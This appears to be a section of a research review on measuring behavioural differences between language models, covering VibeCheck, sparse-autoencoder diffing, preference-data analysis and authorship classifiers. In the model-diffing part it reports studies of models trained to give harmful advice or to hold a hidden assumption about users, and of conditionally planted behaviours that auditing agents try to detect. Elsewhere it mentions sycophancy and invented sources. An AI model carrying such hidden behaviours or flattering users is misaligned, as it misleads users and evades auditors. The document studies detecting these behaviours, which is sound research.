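A positive β means that users tend to prefer the answer higher on that axis. Dunlap and colleagues measure success by the share of new pairs for which the equation correctly predicts the preferred answer. They don't drop axes that fail to predict preferences, because they assume that GPT-4o proposes axes users care about when asked for useful ones.

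The following scores are invented. They show eight pairs of answers on the axis from formal to friendly.

| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Combined score | User preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | B |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 0 | B |

The judges agree on six of the eight pairs, so pₒ is .75. Given how often each judge used each score, pₑ is .36, which makes kappa .61. Separability is (4 − 1)/8, or .375, so the axis passes both tests. Someone who guessed that model A wrote the friendlier answer, and tossed a coin for ties, would be right in (1 + .375)/2, or 69%, of cases. Friendliness predicts users' preferences less well, since they chose the friendlier answer in only three of the five pairs without a tie.

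By the same formula, the cutoff of .05 corresponds to guessing the model correctly only 52.5% of the time. VibeCheck's smallest data set had 218 pairs for discovery. If half of those pairs were ties, an axis on which the two models did not differ at all would still pass the cutoff by chance about 30% of the time.

### VibeCheck's results on models of 2024 and earlier

Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's output with differences that people had found. In an earlier study, 200 annotators had read human and GPT-3.5 answers to the same questions, which yielded ten differences. VibeCheck's top ten axes matched eight of these differences, with three axes about length or detail matching the same one. Some matches are loose. For example, disclaimers about the limits of advice count as a match for refusing questions outside the model's knowledge.

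The program missed that GPT-3.5 makes up facts and sticks to the literal question where people digress. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked both because GPT models themselves have these weaknesses. A simpler explanation for the first is that an invented fact looks like any other to a reader who doesn't check it.

The main test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, ranked about as high as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus there, although GPT-4 often did better on benchmarks. Three other comparisons covered news summaries, math problems and image captions. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are not a guide to current products.

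| Task | Models | Model identified | Preference predicted | Pairs won by first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Llama 3 70B; GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 61% | 50% |
| Summaries | Command X; TNLG v2 | 71% | 61% | 71% |
| Math | GPT-4o; Llama 3 405B | 97% | 73% | 76% |
| Captions | GPT-4V; Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99% | 89% | 80% |

In chat, Llama was funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. It used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as its rivals. Users tended to prefer answers with more humor, formatting and examples and less about ethics, which may help explain Llama's high rank. But while they tended to prefer humor and expressive emotion in writing tasks, they tended to dislike both in science and coding, where logical rigor mattered most.

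For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o list ten common ways in which models differ, without showing it any answers. This preset list identified the model in 72% of chat pairs and predicted user preference in 61%. Reading the answers therefore improved identification by eight percentage points but did not help predict which answers users prefer.

In the other three cases, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the preferences, not people. Cohere's Command X gave its summaries an introduction and a conclusion, while TNLG v2, an older model, wrote in choppy sentences. On math problems that both models had solved, Llama put each step under a heading and explained too much, while GPT-4o was briefer and used more notation. GPT-4V's captions focused on mood and told a story, while Gemini's listed what was in the picture. The comparison used the captions without the images, so a vivid but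 invented description could look as good as an accurate one.

The win rates in the last column provide a baseline for the preference results: the accuracy of always choosing the model that wins more often. Always choosing Command X's summary would have been right in about 71% of cases, ten points above VibeCheck's accuracy. Always choosing GPT-4o in math would also have done slightly better than VibeCheck. VibeCheck beat the baseline by 11 points in chat, where each side won half the pairs, and by 9 points for captions. When one model usually wins, any trait that marks its answers will correlate with preference, whether or not the judges care about the trait. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that users may prefer an "engaging" model because it is accurate.

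### BehaviorBox and sparse autoencoders

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for differences in how well two models predict existing text. They use about 80 million words from web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. They represent each word as a list of 770 numbers, of which 768 describe the word in its context and two are the probabilities the models gave it.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each list of numbers as a weighted sum of features. Factor analysis also explains data as a weighted sum of unobserved components, but it uses the same few factors for all the data. The autoencoder in BehaviorBox has 3,000 features, with about 50 active for an average word. One feature might be active for exclamation marks after emotional statements. Tjuatja and Neubig kept a feature if the models' probabilities for the typical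 word that activates it differed by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the words that activate each feature, and the researchers corrected inaccurate descriptions by hand or discarded the feature.

BehaviorBox was used to compare models from two open families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. The 7-billion-parameter versions were almost equally good overall, with perplexities of 9.86 and 9.80. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between.) BehaviorBox still found kinds of formatting and sentence structure that one of them predicted better. Larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. Post-training raised Llama's perplexity to 13.9, but the chat version predicted some kinds of dialogue better than the base model did.

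These differences are not yet traits, because a model that predicts archaic spelling well may never use it in its own answers. Tjuatja and Neubig present the method as a way to find hypotheses that researchers can then test by other means.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of network to models' answers. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each answer, and an autoencoder trained on its internal activations shows which of about 61,500 labeled features are present. The researchers count how many of each model's answers contain each feature and look for the largest differences. A language model summarizes these differences as statements, and a judge checks each statement against the answers.

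On two data sets with known differences, the top features scored .75 and .80 on a scale where 1 means an exact match with the known difference. Compared with nine other models from 2025 on 1,000 chat prompts, Grok 4 more often pointed out ambiguities in the question (by 20 percentage points) and invited the user to continue (by 46 points). Across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, answers increasingly mentioned trade-offs, and offers of a specific follow-up appeared with GPT-4.1.

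The method cost between one-eighth and one-half as much as having language models read and compare the answers, and the differences it found were larger on average. But it can only find differences for which the autoencoder has a feature, and the autoencoder's features depend on its training data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not consider their methods definitive.

### Do simpler methods do as well?

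Researchers now often call such comparisons model diffing. GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing* describes the idea as reviewing a model the way programmers review software, by examining what changed since the previous version.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a method much like VibeCheck with an adapted version of the one by Jiang and colleagues. Both methods proposed differences based on answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and a judge tested these differences on 500 other prompts. The frequency f of a difference is the share of answer pairs in which the judge sees the behavior more strongly in one answer. Its accuracy a is the share of those pairs in which the stronger answer came from the expected model.

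VibeCheck's separability score combines frequency (f) and accuracy (a) as s = f(2a − 1). In the invented example, the frequency is 5/8 and the accuracy is 4/5, so the score is .625 × .6 = .375. Combining the two loses important information, because a difference that appears in 10% of pairs and always points the right way scores .1, and so does one that appears in every pair but points the right way only 55% of the time.

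In the first test case, researchers had trained a small Qwen model on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful advice more generally. The statement that it "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 3.4% of the pairs, but was accurate in 100% of those. Its separability is therefore .034, so VibeCheck's cutoff would have removed the most important difference between the two models. The method based on language models also detected that the modified model's answers were much shorter (68 tokens on average against 496), which the autoencoder method did not.

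The second case was a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method discovered this assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to reveal it, and even on those it appeared in fewer than 7% of answers.

In the third case, both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the newer version used more tables, which appeared in 13.9% of its answers and 0.7% of the older version's.

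Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, and differed mainly in the level of description. For example, where one method's output was that a model "uses tables to present organized and structured information", the autoencoder method's output was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. The first kind of description is closer to what trait research needs. Kempf and colleagues also compared the models' next-word probabilities directly, which mostly revealed formatting habits, such as bold text in place of headings.

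### How many reported differences hold up

A language model asked to find differences will nearly always report some, so researchers need to know how many are real. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) criticize VibeCheck for lacking rigorous statistical validation in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They compared models before and after a modification. For each group of related prompts, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and wrote one statement of how the models differ. A second language model then read the statement and new answers, without knowing which model had written them, and scored how well each answer fit the statement's description of each model. The researchers accepted a statement if these scores distinguished the two models, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries at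 5%.

The prompts came in three sets: statements about personality and values, prompts from a data set called BOLD that was designed to bring out stereotypes, and questions about common misconceptions. The table shows how many statements passed, averaged over three runs.

| Modification | Personality (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
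| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

For the edited model, 94 of the 135 statements about personality prompts failed the test, although each had seemed a plausible summary of real answers. Some of the 94 may describe real differences too small for the test to detect. The zero in the last row is reassuring because it shows that the procedure does not always find differences.

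Researchers can measure the strength of an accepted difference by the chance that the judge scores a random answer from one model above a random answer from the other, where .5 means no difference. The averages ranged from .58 for removing knowledge of Harry Potter to .74 for training on another model's reasoning.

A statement can also pass the test even if parts of it are false. One accepted statement covered narrative asides, contradictory claims, step-by-step reasoning and openness about being an AI. The judge could have told the models apart by any one of these. Pope and colleagues therefore use a language model to divide the statements into themes, but they have not yet tested the themes separately.

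In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared pairs of models using an agent that writes its own prompts. The agent has ten turns, can request up to five answers at a time from each model, and assumes at the start that the two models are identical. The team ran it 50 times on each pair. When comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, the agent found that the newer model adds emojis when asked to sound enthusiastic, even in a speech script, and that the older one often added a suicide helpline when refusing to explain how to make weapons. The team says the findings held up in spot checks, which are weaker evidence than a blind test on new answers.

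The agent rarely reported a difference when the two models were the same. In another test, the team planted behaviors that appeared only under certain conditions, such as answering in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent was better at finding the behavior than the condition that triggered it. The same agent both proposes and checks findings, and the team expects that giving these jobs to separate agents would reduce false reports.

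The agent also failed to discover that the modified Gemma model assumes its users are women. The team attributes this to the model's training, which changed so much else that other differences stood out more. That is only part of the explanation, because the assumption shows when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. The agent could have asked such a question, but it had no reason to in an open search. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could reveal what its answers don't. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies such a method to models with different designs, as a first step that needs validation by other means.

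### From a difference between two models to a dimension

None of these comparisons yields trait dimensions on its own. Two models' averages can differ along only one dimension, just as the three voice assistants could differ along only two. Llama's humor, formatting and silence on ethics are all part of that one difference, so the averages can't show whether they are one trait or three. Scores for individual pairs of answers can show whether humor and formatting occur on the same prompts, but not whether models that joke more also tend to use more formatting.

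Eighty models form 3,160 pairs, and each pair would produce its own axes in its own words, so comparing every pair would not solve the problem by itself. Researchers would do better to treat VibeCheck's axes as a word list, like the adjectives in the psycho-lexical method. They could pool the axes from many pairs, score every model on all of them and factor-analyze the scores. If they scored each model against one fixed reference model, they would have to choose the reference carefully, because nearly every model looks wordy next to a very terse one. Dunlap and colleagues hope to extend their system to more models. The autoencoder method is already closer to this goal, since it describes each answer separately and so describes all models with the same features.

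The axes also depend on the model that proposes them. GPT-4o's preset list did nearly as well as the discovered axes, which suggests that it would have proposed many of them anyway. VibeCheck's search among misclassified pairs is meant to find less obvious axes, but Dunlap and colleagues report that repeated runs can still produce different vibes. Axes can also come from people. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) collected 40 public reports in which people compared models informally, on sites such as YouTube and Reddit, and used language models only to extract the criteria.

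The choice of prompts matters at least as much. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to coding problems showed structured thinking 19 points more often than without the message. This change within one model was about as large as the gap between Grok 4 and its rivals in how often they pointed out ambiguities. *Taxi* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that investigate possible security flaws. On a scale where 1 means the same mix of actions, two different models working on the same case scored .58, one model on two different cases scored .29, and unrelated runs scored .23. Using the same model thus made runs only slightly more similar.

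Pope and colleagues address this problem by also testing each statement on other groups of prompts. Most accepted differences still held there but were weaker. For reasoning training, the average fell from .74 to .69 on the personality prompts. Kempf and colleagues recommend choosing prompts that suit the behavior of interest, which makes a search more sensitive but requires the researcher to suspect the behavior beforehand.

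### Model judges as measuring instruments

Every method here except BehaviorBox relies on model judges to confirm its findings, but judges can agree and still be wrong. Suppose two models are equally friendly, but both judges mistake length for friendliness in the same 20% of pairs and call the rest ties. If model A's answer is longer in 90% of those 20%, its separability on friendliness is .18 − .02, or .16, more than three times VibeCheck's cutoff, and kappa is 1 because the judges agree on every pair. Contreras's questionnaire study raised the same concern, since model judges there agreed with models' self-reports on responsiveness much more than people did.

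Judges may also favor their own answers. Llama 3 70B was one of the two judges in the chat comparison and one of the models under study, and GPT-4o helped judge the math comparison, which it won. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that their inexpensive judges are often wrong. Swapping the order of the answers removes only the bias toward the first or second position.

Even a single judge can be inconsistent. In the Gemma experiment, two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women". The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled only one of them as assuming a female reader.

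Pope and colleagues expect the judge to make errors, so they test it on new answers without telling it which model wrote them. This shows that a statement helps the judge tell two models apart, but the judge may still be responding to something other than what the statement describes. Researchers can measure some traits by counting, without a judge, as Kempf and colleagues did for answer length and tables. Humor and warmth are harder to count, so judges' scores for these traits need to be checked against people's ratings.

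## Traits in human preference data and across model versions

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt a person liked better. In post-training, developers use these data to train a reward model to predict people's choices, then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Chatbot Arena uses the same kind of data to rank models, and VibeCheck used Chatbot Arena's votes to test whether an axis predicts preference. Voters don't have to name any trait, but researchers can infer which traits they favor by checking how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones.

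### How Feedback Forensics scores a trait

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit that scores 40 traits. The researchers gathered candidate traits bottom-up, from studies of model quirks and rater biases, online discussions of models' personalities, and differences that programs had found automatically. These programs included VibeCheck and *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), which compresses preference data into a short list of principles. The researchers then selected traits by hand, looking for ones that several sources mentioned, that worked well in experiments and that seemed informative, although some met only two of these criteria.

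The 40 traits cover format, tone, engagement and sycophancy, safety, and reasoning. They form fewer than 40 separate dimensions, since the list includes both "is more verbose" and "is more concise". The researchers did not factor-analyze models' scores.

A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and picks the one that shows a trait more. It can also answer "both" or "none", which count as ties. The program then compares the judge's picks with people's votes, to find which traits voters favor. To find which traits a model exhibits, it replaces the votes with a label that always picks that model's answer. In both cases the score is

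strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance in those pairs. The judge sees the two answers in random order, so the researchers fix chance agreement at .5, which makes κ = (pₒ − .5)/.5 = 2pₒ − 1.

Suppose the judge finds one answer more polite in 400 of 1,000 pairs, and voters chose the more polite answer in 260 of those 400. Relevance is .40, pₒ is .65 and κ is .30, so politeness has a strength of .12. Subtracting the 140 disagreements from the 260 agreements and dividing by 1,000 gives the same figure.

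This is the same formula as VibeCheck's separability score, so rare traits score low here too. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, voters chose the more offensive answer in 87% of the pairs that differed in offensiveness. But there were only 70 such pairs, so the strength was .005.

To check the judge, two of the researchers labeled 101 pairs on ten traits without seeing its choices. When the judge and the researchers both marked a trait as relevant, they chose the same answer 88% of the time on average, which is also how often the two researchers agreed with each other. For factual correctness, the judge matched them only 64% of the time.

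### Traits that raters favor

Findeis and colleagues applied the toolkit to three data sets. The Chatbot Arena sample dates from the summer of 2024. In MultiPref, two experts, two other people and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 pairs of responses. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, mostly about values and controversial topics.

| Trait of the answer | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref (people) | PRISM |
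|---|---|---|---|
| more verbose | .16 | .34 | .26 |
| more structured formatting | .17 | .23 | .09 |
| more examples | .10 | .22 | .11 |
| more factually correct | .11 | .07 | .13 |
| more confident | .10 | .06 | .10 |
| more polite | .01 | .14 | .15 |
| more formal | .03 | .08 | .17 |
| refuses to answer | −.05 | .01 | −.05 |
| more concise | −.09 | −.29 | −.23 |

Raters favored longer answers in all three data sets, but the preferences were modest. On Chatbot Arena, for example, the preference for formatting had a strength of .17, which means that voters chose the more structured answer in 62% of the pairs that differed in structure. Politeness and formality hardly mattered there, but PRISM's raters favored both.

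In MultiPref, the strength of verbosity was .30 to .32 for experts, .37 for non-experts and .38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may follow simpler rules. If so, replacing human raters with a model would strengthen the pressure toward long answers.

### Preferences found without a fixed list

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derive the features from the data. They convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder represents each difference using about four of 32 features. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values on a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another model applies this description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the resulting labels correlate with its values. A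 logistic regression then relates the features to people's choices while holding the difference in word count constant.

On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. Refusing the request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that data set. Refusal has a strength of only −.05 in the table because just 7% of the pairs differed in refusal. In those pairs, voters rejected the refusing answer about seven times out of eight. In many of them, the refusal was the correct response to a harmful request.

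The features predicted choices well above chance, achieving about two thirds of a trained reward model's gain over chance. Many preferences were specific to one data set. An informal tone helped on Chatbot Arena but hurt in PRISM, and jokes helped on Reddit but hurt in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) also found features without a fixed list. It linked higher preference to clear sections in HH-RLHF and to longer, more detailed answers in the Reddit data.

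Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences people express from those a data set can measure. If both answers in every pair are polite, the votes contain no information about politeness. In the PRISM data set, the answers came from 21 models and differed in style, tone and whether the model refused. In the Community Alignment data set, one model was told to express diverse values and wrote all four candidate answers, which differed more in topic, such as luxury or budget travel. Even a rich set of preference features is therefore not necessarily a set of model traits.

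### Length, formatting and the question of cause

These results are all associations, so a favored trait may not have caused the choice. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues attribute this mainly to prompts where sustainability was irrelevant, rather than to the raters' politics, since most raters were politically center or left-leaning. Likewise, a voter may choose a long answer because it contains the fact she needed.

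Researchers can reduce the problem by accounting for how good each model is. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. They used an extended Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)))

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' overall ratings, Δ_f is the standardized difference in feature f between the two answers, and γ_f is that feature's association with winning. The team counted only text the user could see when voting. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, had introduced this kind of correction for length, headers and lists. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and sentiment.

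An increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning when the equation included all features but no model ratings. Adding the ratings reduced this to 11%, which would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. Much of the apparent effect of bold text therefore came from differences between models. Longer answers had 8% higher odds. Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, had a larger association, at 17%.

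Correcting for formatting alone moved one version of Mistral Large from third place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. But the corrected ranking did not match ability tests any better, so the correction may remove real quality along with bias. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed can separate quality from bias.

People's own accounts of what they value are of limited help in identifying the traits they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared PRISM participants' ratings with the priorities they had stated earlier, such as factuality and safety. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the stated priorities. Specific requests were more informative, as participants who asked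 for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

The preference for length also depends on the task. In the role-play comparisons of *SocialArena* (2026), the winning answer was the longer one only 51% of the time. Those answers were short, and raters had to justify every choice. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better answer was nearly always the longer one, but raters chose it about as often when the gap in length was smallest (64%) as when it was largest (66%).

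A trait can spread through training even if it did not cause the votes, because a reward model learns whatever predicts them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, a model trained with a reward model based on English data used many more headers, lists and bold phrases. The researchers attribute this to a preference already present in the reward model.

### How model families and versions compare

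Findeis and colleagues collected answers to 500 Chatbot Arena prompts from four Claude models, three ChatGPT models and three Gemini models, and scored each model's answers against GPT-4o's. A positive strength score means the model shows the trait more than GPT-4o does. Each cell lists the scores in the order the models appear in the heading.

| Trait | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.7 | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.3 Chat | Gemini 2.5, 3 and 3.1 Pro |
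|---|---|---|---|
| more verbose | −.26, .09, −.04, .09 | .23, −.85, −.58 | .74, .38, .59 |
| more bold and italics | −.42, .11, .32, .34 | .69, −.50, −.43 | .71, .65, .68 |
| more confident | .00, .07, .14, .20 | .13, −.12, .01 | .57, .41, .48 |
| compliments the user's question | −.07, −.02, −.05, −.01 | .20, −.10, .00 | .55, −.03, .03 |
| ends with a follow-up question | −.03, .06, .06, .23 | .46, .07, .16 | −.14, −.15, −.10 |

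Gemini models wrote the longest answers and used a lot of bold text in every version. Claude models used more formatting over time. The ten models hardly differed on refusal or on offensive and illegal content, but the researchers had removed offensive prompts, so the models had few chances to differ.

Findeis and colleagues then measured how much each model family changed. For each trait, they subtracted the family's lowest score from its highest, then averaged these differences over all 40 traits. For example, the difference in bold text among the ChatGPT models is .69 − (−.50) = 1.19. The average was .26 for ChatGPT and .13 for both Claude and Gemini. The ChatGPT figure excludes GPT-4o, which is older than the other models, and the three versions it covers were released closer together than the Claude or Gemini models.

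Even identical models would score above zero, because noise would make their highest and lowest scores differ. The published confidence intervals suggest that noise alone would produce a mean of about .03, so all three families did change. Most of ChatGPT's figure comes from the change between GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.1 Chat, when answers became much shorter and plainer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 differ by only .09 on average. Four overlapping traits (verbosity, conciseness, structure and bold text) also have a large effect on the averages. Without them, the averages are .17 for ChatGPT, .12 for Gemini and .10 for Claude. ChatGPT still changed most, but the evidence points more to a large change in format than to a generally unstable character.

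### A trait of the model, the family or the release?

If versions of one product differ as much as rival products do, "ChatGPT is concise" describes only particular releases. One way to check is to calculate the share of variance among the ten models that lies between the three families, which would average 22% if the scores were random. The published data allow this calculation for two judges, because Findeis and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Haiku 4.5.

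| Trait | Variance between families, Gemini judge | Variance between families, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| more verbose | 65% | 68% |
| more bold and italics | 43% | 47% |
| compliments the user's question | 25% | 35% |
| more confident | 86% | 4% |

Verbosity is partly a family trait, mainly because all three Gemini models are wordy. Complimenting the user was largely limited to Gemini 2.5 Pro and had nearly vanished by Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence looks like the clearest family trait with one judge, but the difference between families disappears with the other. The two judges may apply "confident" differently, or the Gemini judge may favor its own family's style. They agreed better on most traits, with a median correlation of .83 between their rankings of the ten models. These percentages are rough because each family has only three or four models and the Claude sample switches from Sonnet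 to the larger Opus.

A model's name may refer to more than one release. In April 2025, Meta published Llama 4 Maverick while an experimental version was on Chatbot Arena. When Findeis and colleagues compared the two, the experimental version was more verbose (.97), used more bold and italics (.96) and was more enthusiastic (.95). Chatbot Arena voters favored all three traits to some degree, which fits the suspicion that Meta had tuned this version for votes but doesn't prove it.

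Providers also update models without changing their names. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and contradicted users more. It also found that tests of one model through the same interface gave very different results two months apart. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing two samples from an unchanged model to learn how large a difference chance produces. Settings can also hide a change in behavior. When Kaplan trained a small reasoning model partly on harmful medical advice, the change was almost invisible until he switched the model's reasoning off.

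For these reasons, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats evidence that a model's scores are reliable as valid only for the version tested. Evidence that a dimension exists can remain valid after a model's score on it changes. The drop in verbosity from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, makes "ChatGPT is wordy" outdated but confirms that models differ in verbosity. Agent logs also showed traits shifting with release date. Researchers can therefore treat each release as a separate subject in a factor analysis, which adds variation that a sample of one model per developer would miss. However, releases from the same developer are not independent.

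## Recognizing a model from its text and grammar

Findeis and colleagues scored releases on traits they had named beforehand, but a classifier can tell models apart without named traits. If it can learn from sample texts to identify which model wrote a new text, the models must differ consistently in some way, even if nobody yet knows how.

### Telling five chatbots apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, using 10,000 for training and the rest for testing. The classifier was a language model adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers, with an extra layer that picks the source. It was right for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% for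 guessing. With ten sources, its accuracy was 92.2%.

Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Post-training made a bigger difference than size. The classifier distinguished the 7-billion-parameter base model from its instruction-tuned version in 96.8% of cases, but it told the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions apart in only 63.1%.

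The differences also hold across prompts. Classifiers trained on four small models' answers to one set of prompts were right 88% to 99% of the time on three other sets. Asking for plain text, or for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, lowered accuracy by only three to five points. Sampling settings, which control how a model picks each word, were barely detectable. When one model generated answers with different sampling methods, a classifier could tell any two methods apart at most 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

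### What carries the signal

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version. The table also shows results for four base models, which continued web pages instead of answering questions.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chatbots | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| full text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| words only, no punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
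| words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| formatting only, text blanked out | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| one-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Much of what identifies a chatbot is its choice of words. Shuffling the words in text already stripped of punctuation and formatting lowered accuracy by only about six more points. Even a simple logistic regression on single words and word pairs identified the chatbot 85.5% of the time. Its strongest clues for ChatGPT included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and for Claude "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other chatbots. The first token of an answer alone gave about 50% accuracy.

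Formatting identified the chatbots well but the base models poorly, so formatting habits probably come from post-training. ChatGPT often put the key point of each list item in bold, while Claude used plain lists and wrote many answers without bold text or headings.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact wording. The classifier's accuracy on these texts is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a paraphrase can keep an answer's length, order of points and level of detail, and a Chinese translation will usually include an equivalent for a word like "certainly". Accuracy was much lower on the summaries, which remove more of these features. Because the researchers retrained the classifier each time, the results also don't show that one trained on English answers could recognize the same chatbot in Chinese.

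### Why accuracy does not count dimensions

An accuracy of 97.1% shows that the five chatbots differ, but many different structures could produce it. Suppose the chatbots differ only in verbosity, and each one's average is 4.2 standard deviations from the next, where the standard deviation is that of a single chatbot's answers. A program that assigns each answer to the chatbot with the nearest average would then be right 97.1% of the time using only one dimension.

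Many small differences between two models can together make their text easy to tell apart. If the models differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each of 400 uncorrelated features, a classifier using one feature identifies the author only 54% of the time. With all 400 features, the models are 0.2 × √400 = 4 standard deviations apart, and accuracy rises to 97.7%. Accuracy depends on the total distance between the models, so it doesn't show how many directions they differ in.

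The accuracies for pairs of models reveal little about how many dimensions the five chatbots differ along. If all five lay on one line, those at opposite ends would be much easier to tell apart than neighbors. But the ten pairs scored between 97.2% and 99.9%, and a distance of five standard deviations is enough for 99.4%, so greater distances barely raise the accuracy. In any case, the averages of five chatbots can differ along at most four dimensions.

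### Later versions and current models

A classifier can lose accuracy when chatbots are updated. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained the method of Sun and colleagues on short texts from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), using the oldest of four versions in each. On new texts from those versions, accuracy was 99.6% for the kinds of text used in training and 95.0% for patents and Stack Exchange posts, which were not used in training. On later versions, accuracy fell to 72.0% for the kinds of text used in training and 65.3% for patents and Stack Exchange posts.

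A model's style therefore carries over to new subjects much better than to the next release, though some family resemblance remains. Ko and colleagues also adapted a small language model to each family's texts, then assigned each new text to the family whose adapted model gave it the highest probability, with a limit on how much any single word could count. This method identified the correct family for 84.3% of the texts from later versions.

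Some current models can do the task without training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They asked other models to name each text's author without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35.1% of texts from the other eight developers. GPT-6.1 Sol's figures were 58.8% and 0.2%. Naming the exact model was much harder, and Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

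The models also had to explain their answers, and the three most accurate described each developer's style in similar terms. In their accounts, GPT points out gaps in the evidence and often uses aphorisms, Claude treats opposing views charitably and ends quietly, and Gemini uses many adjectives and invents named sources in news articles. These descriptions are useful hypotheses, but a model that has recognized a Gemini text may mention clichés because Gemini is known for them. Some cues are easy to check by counting, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and GPT's missing comma before "and" in lists.

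Training on another model's output can transfer its style. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling the models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. This may explain some of the errors in identifying recent models. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 77% of texts by Kimi K2.6 to its developer, Moonshot, but Fable 5.2 and two other models attributed nearly all texts by the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude.

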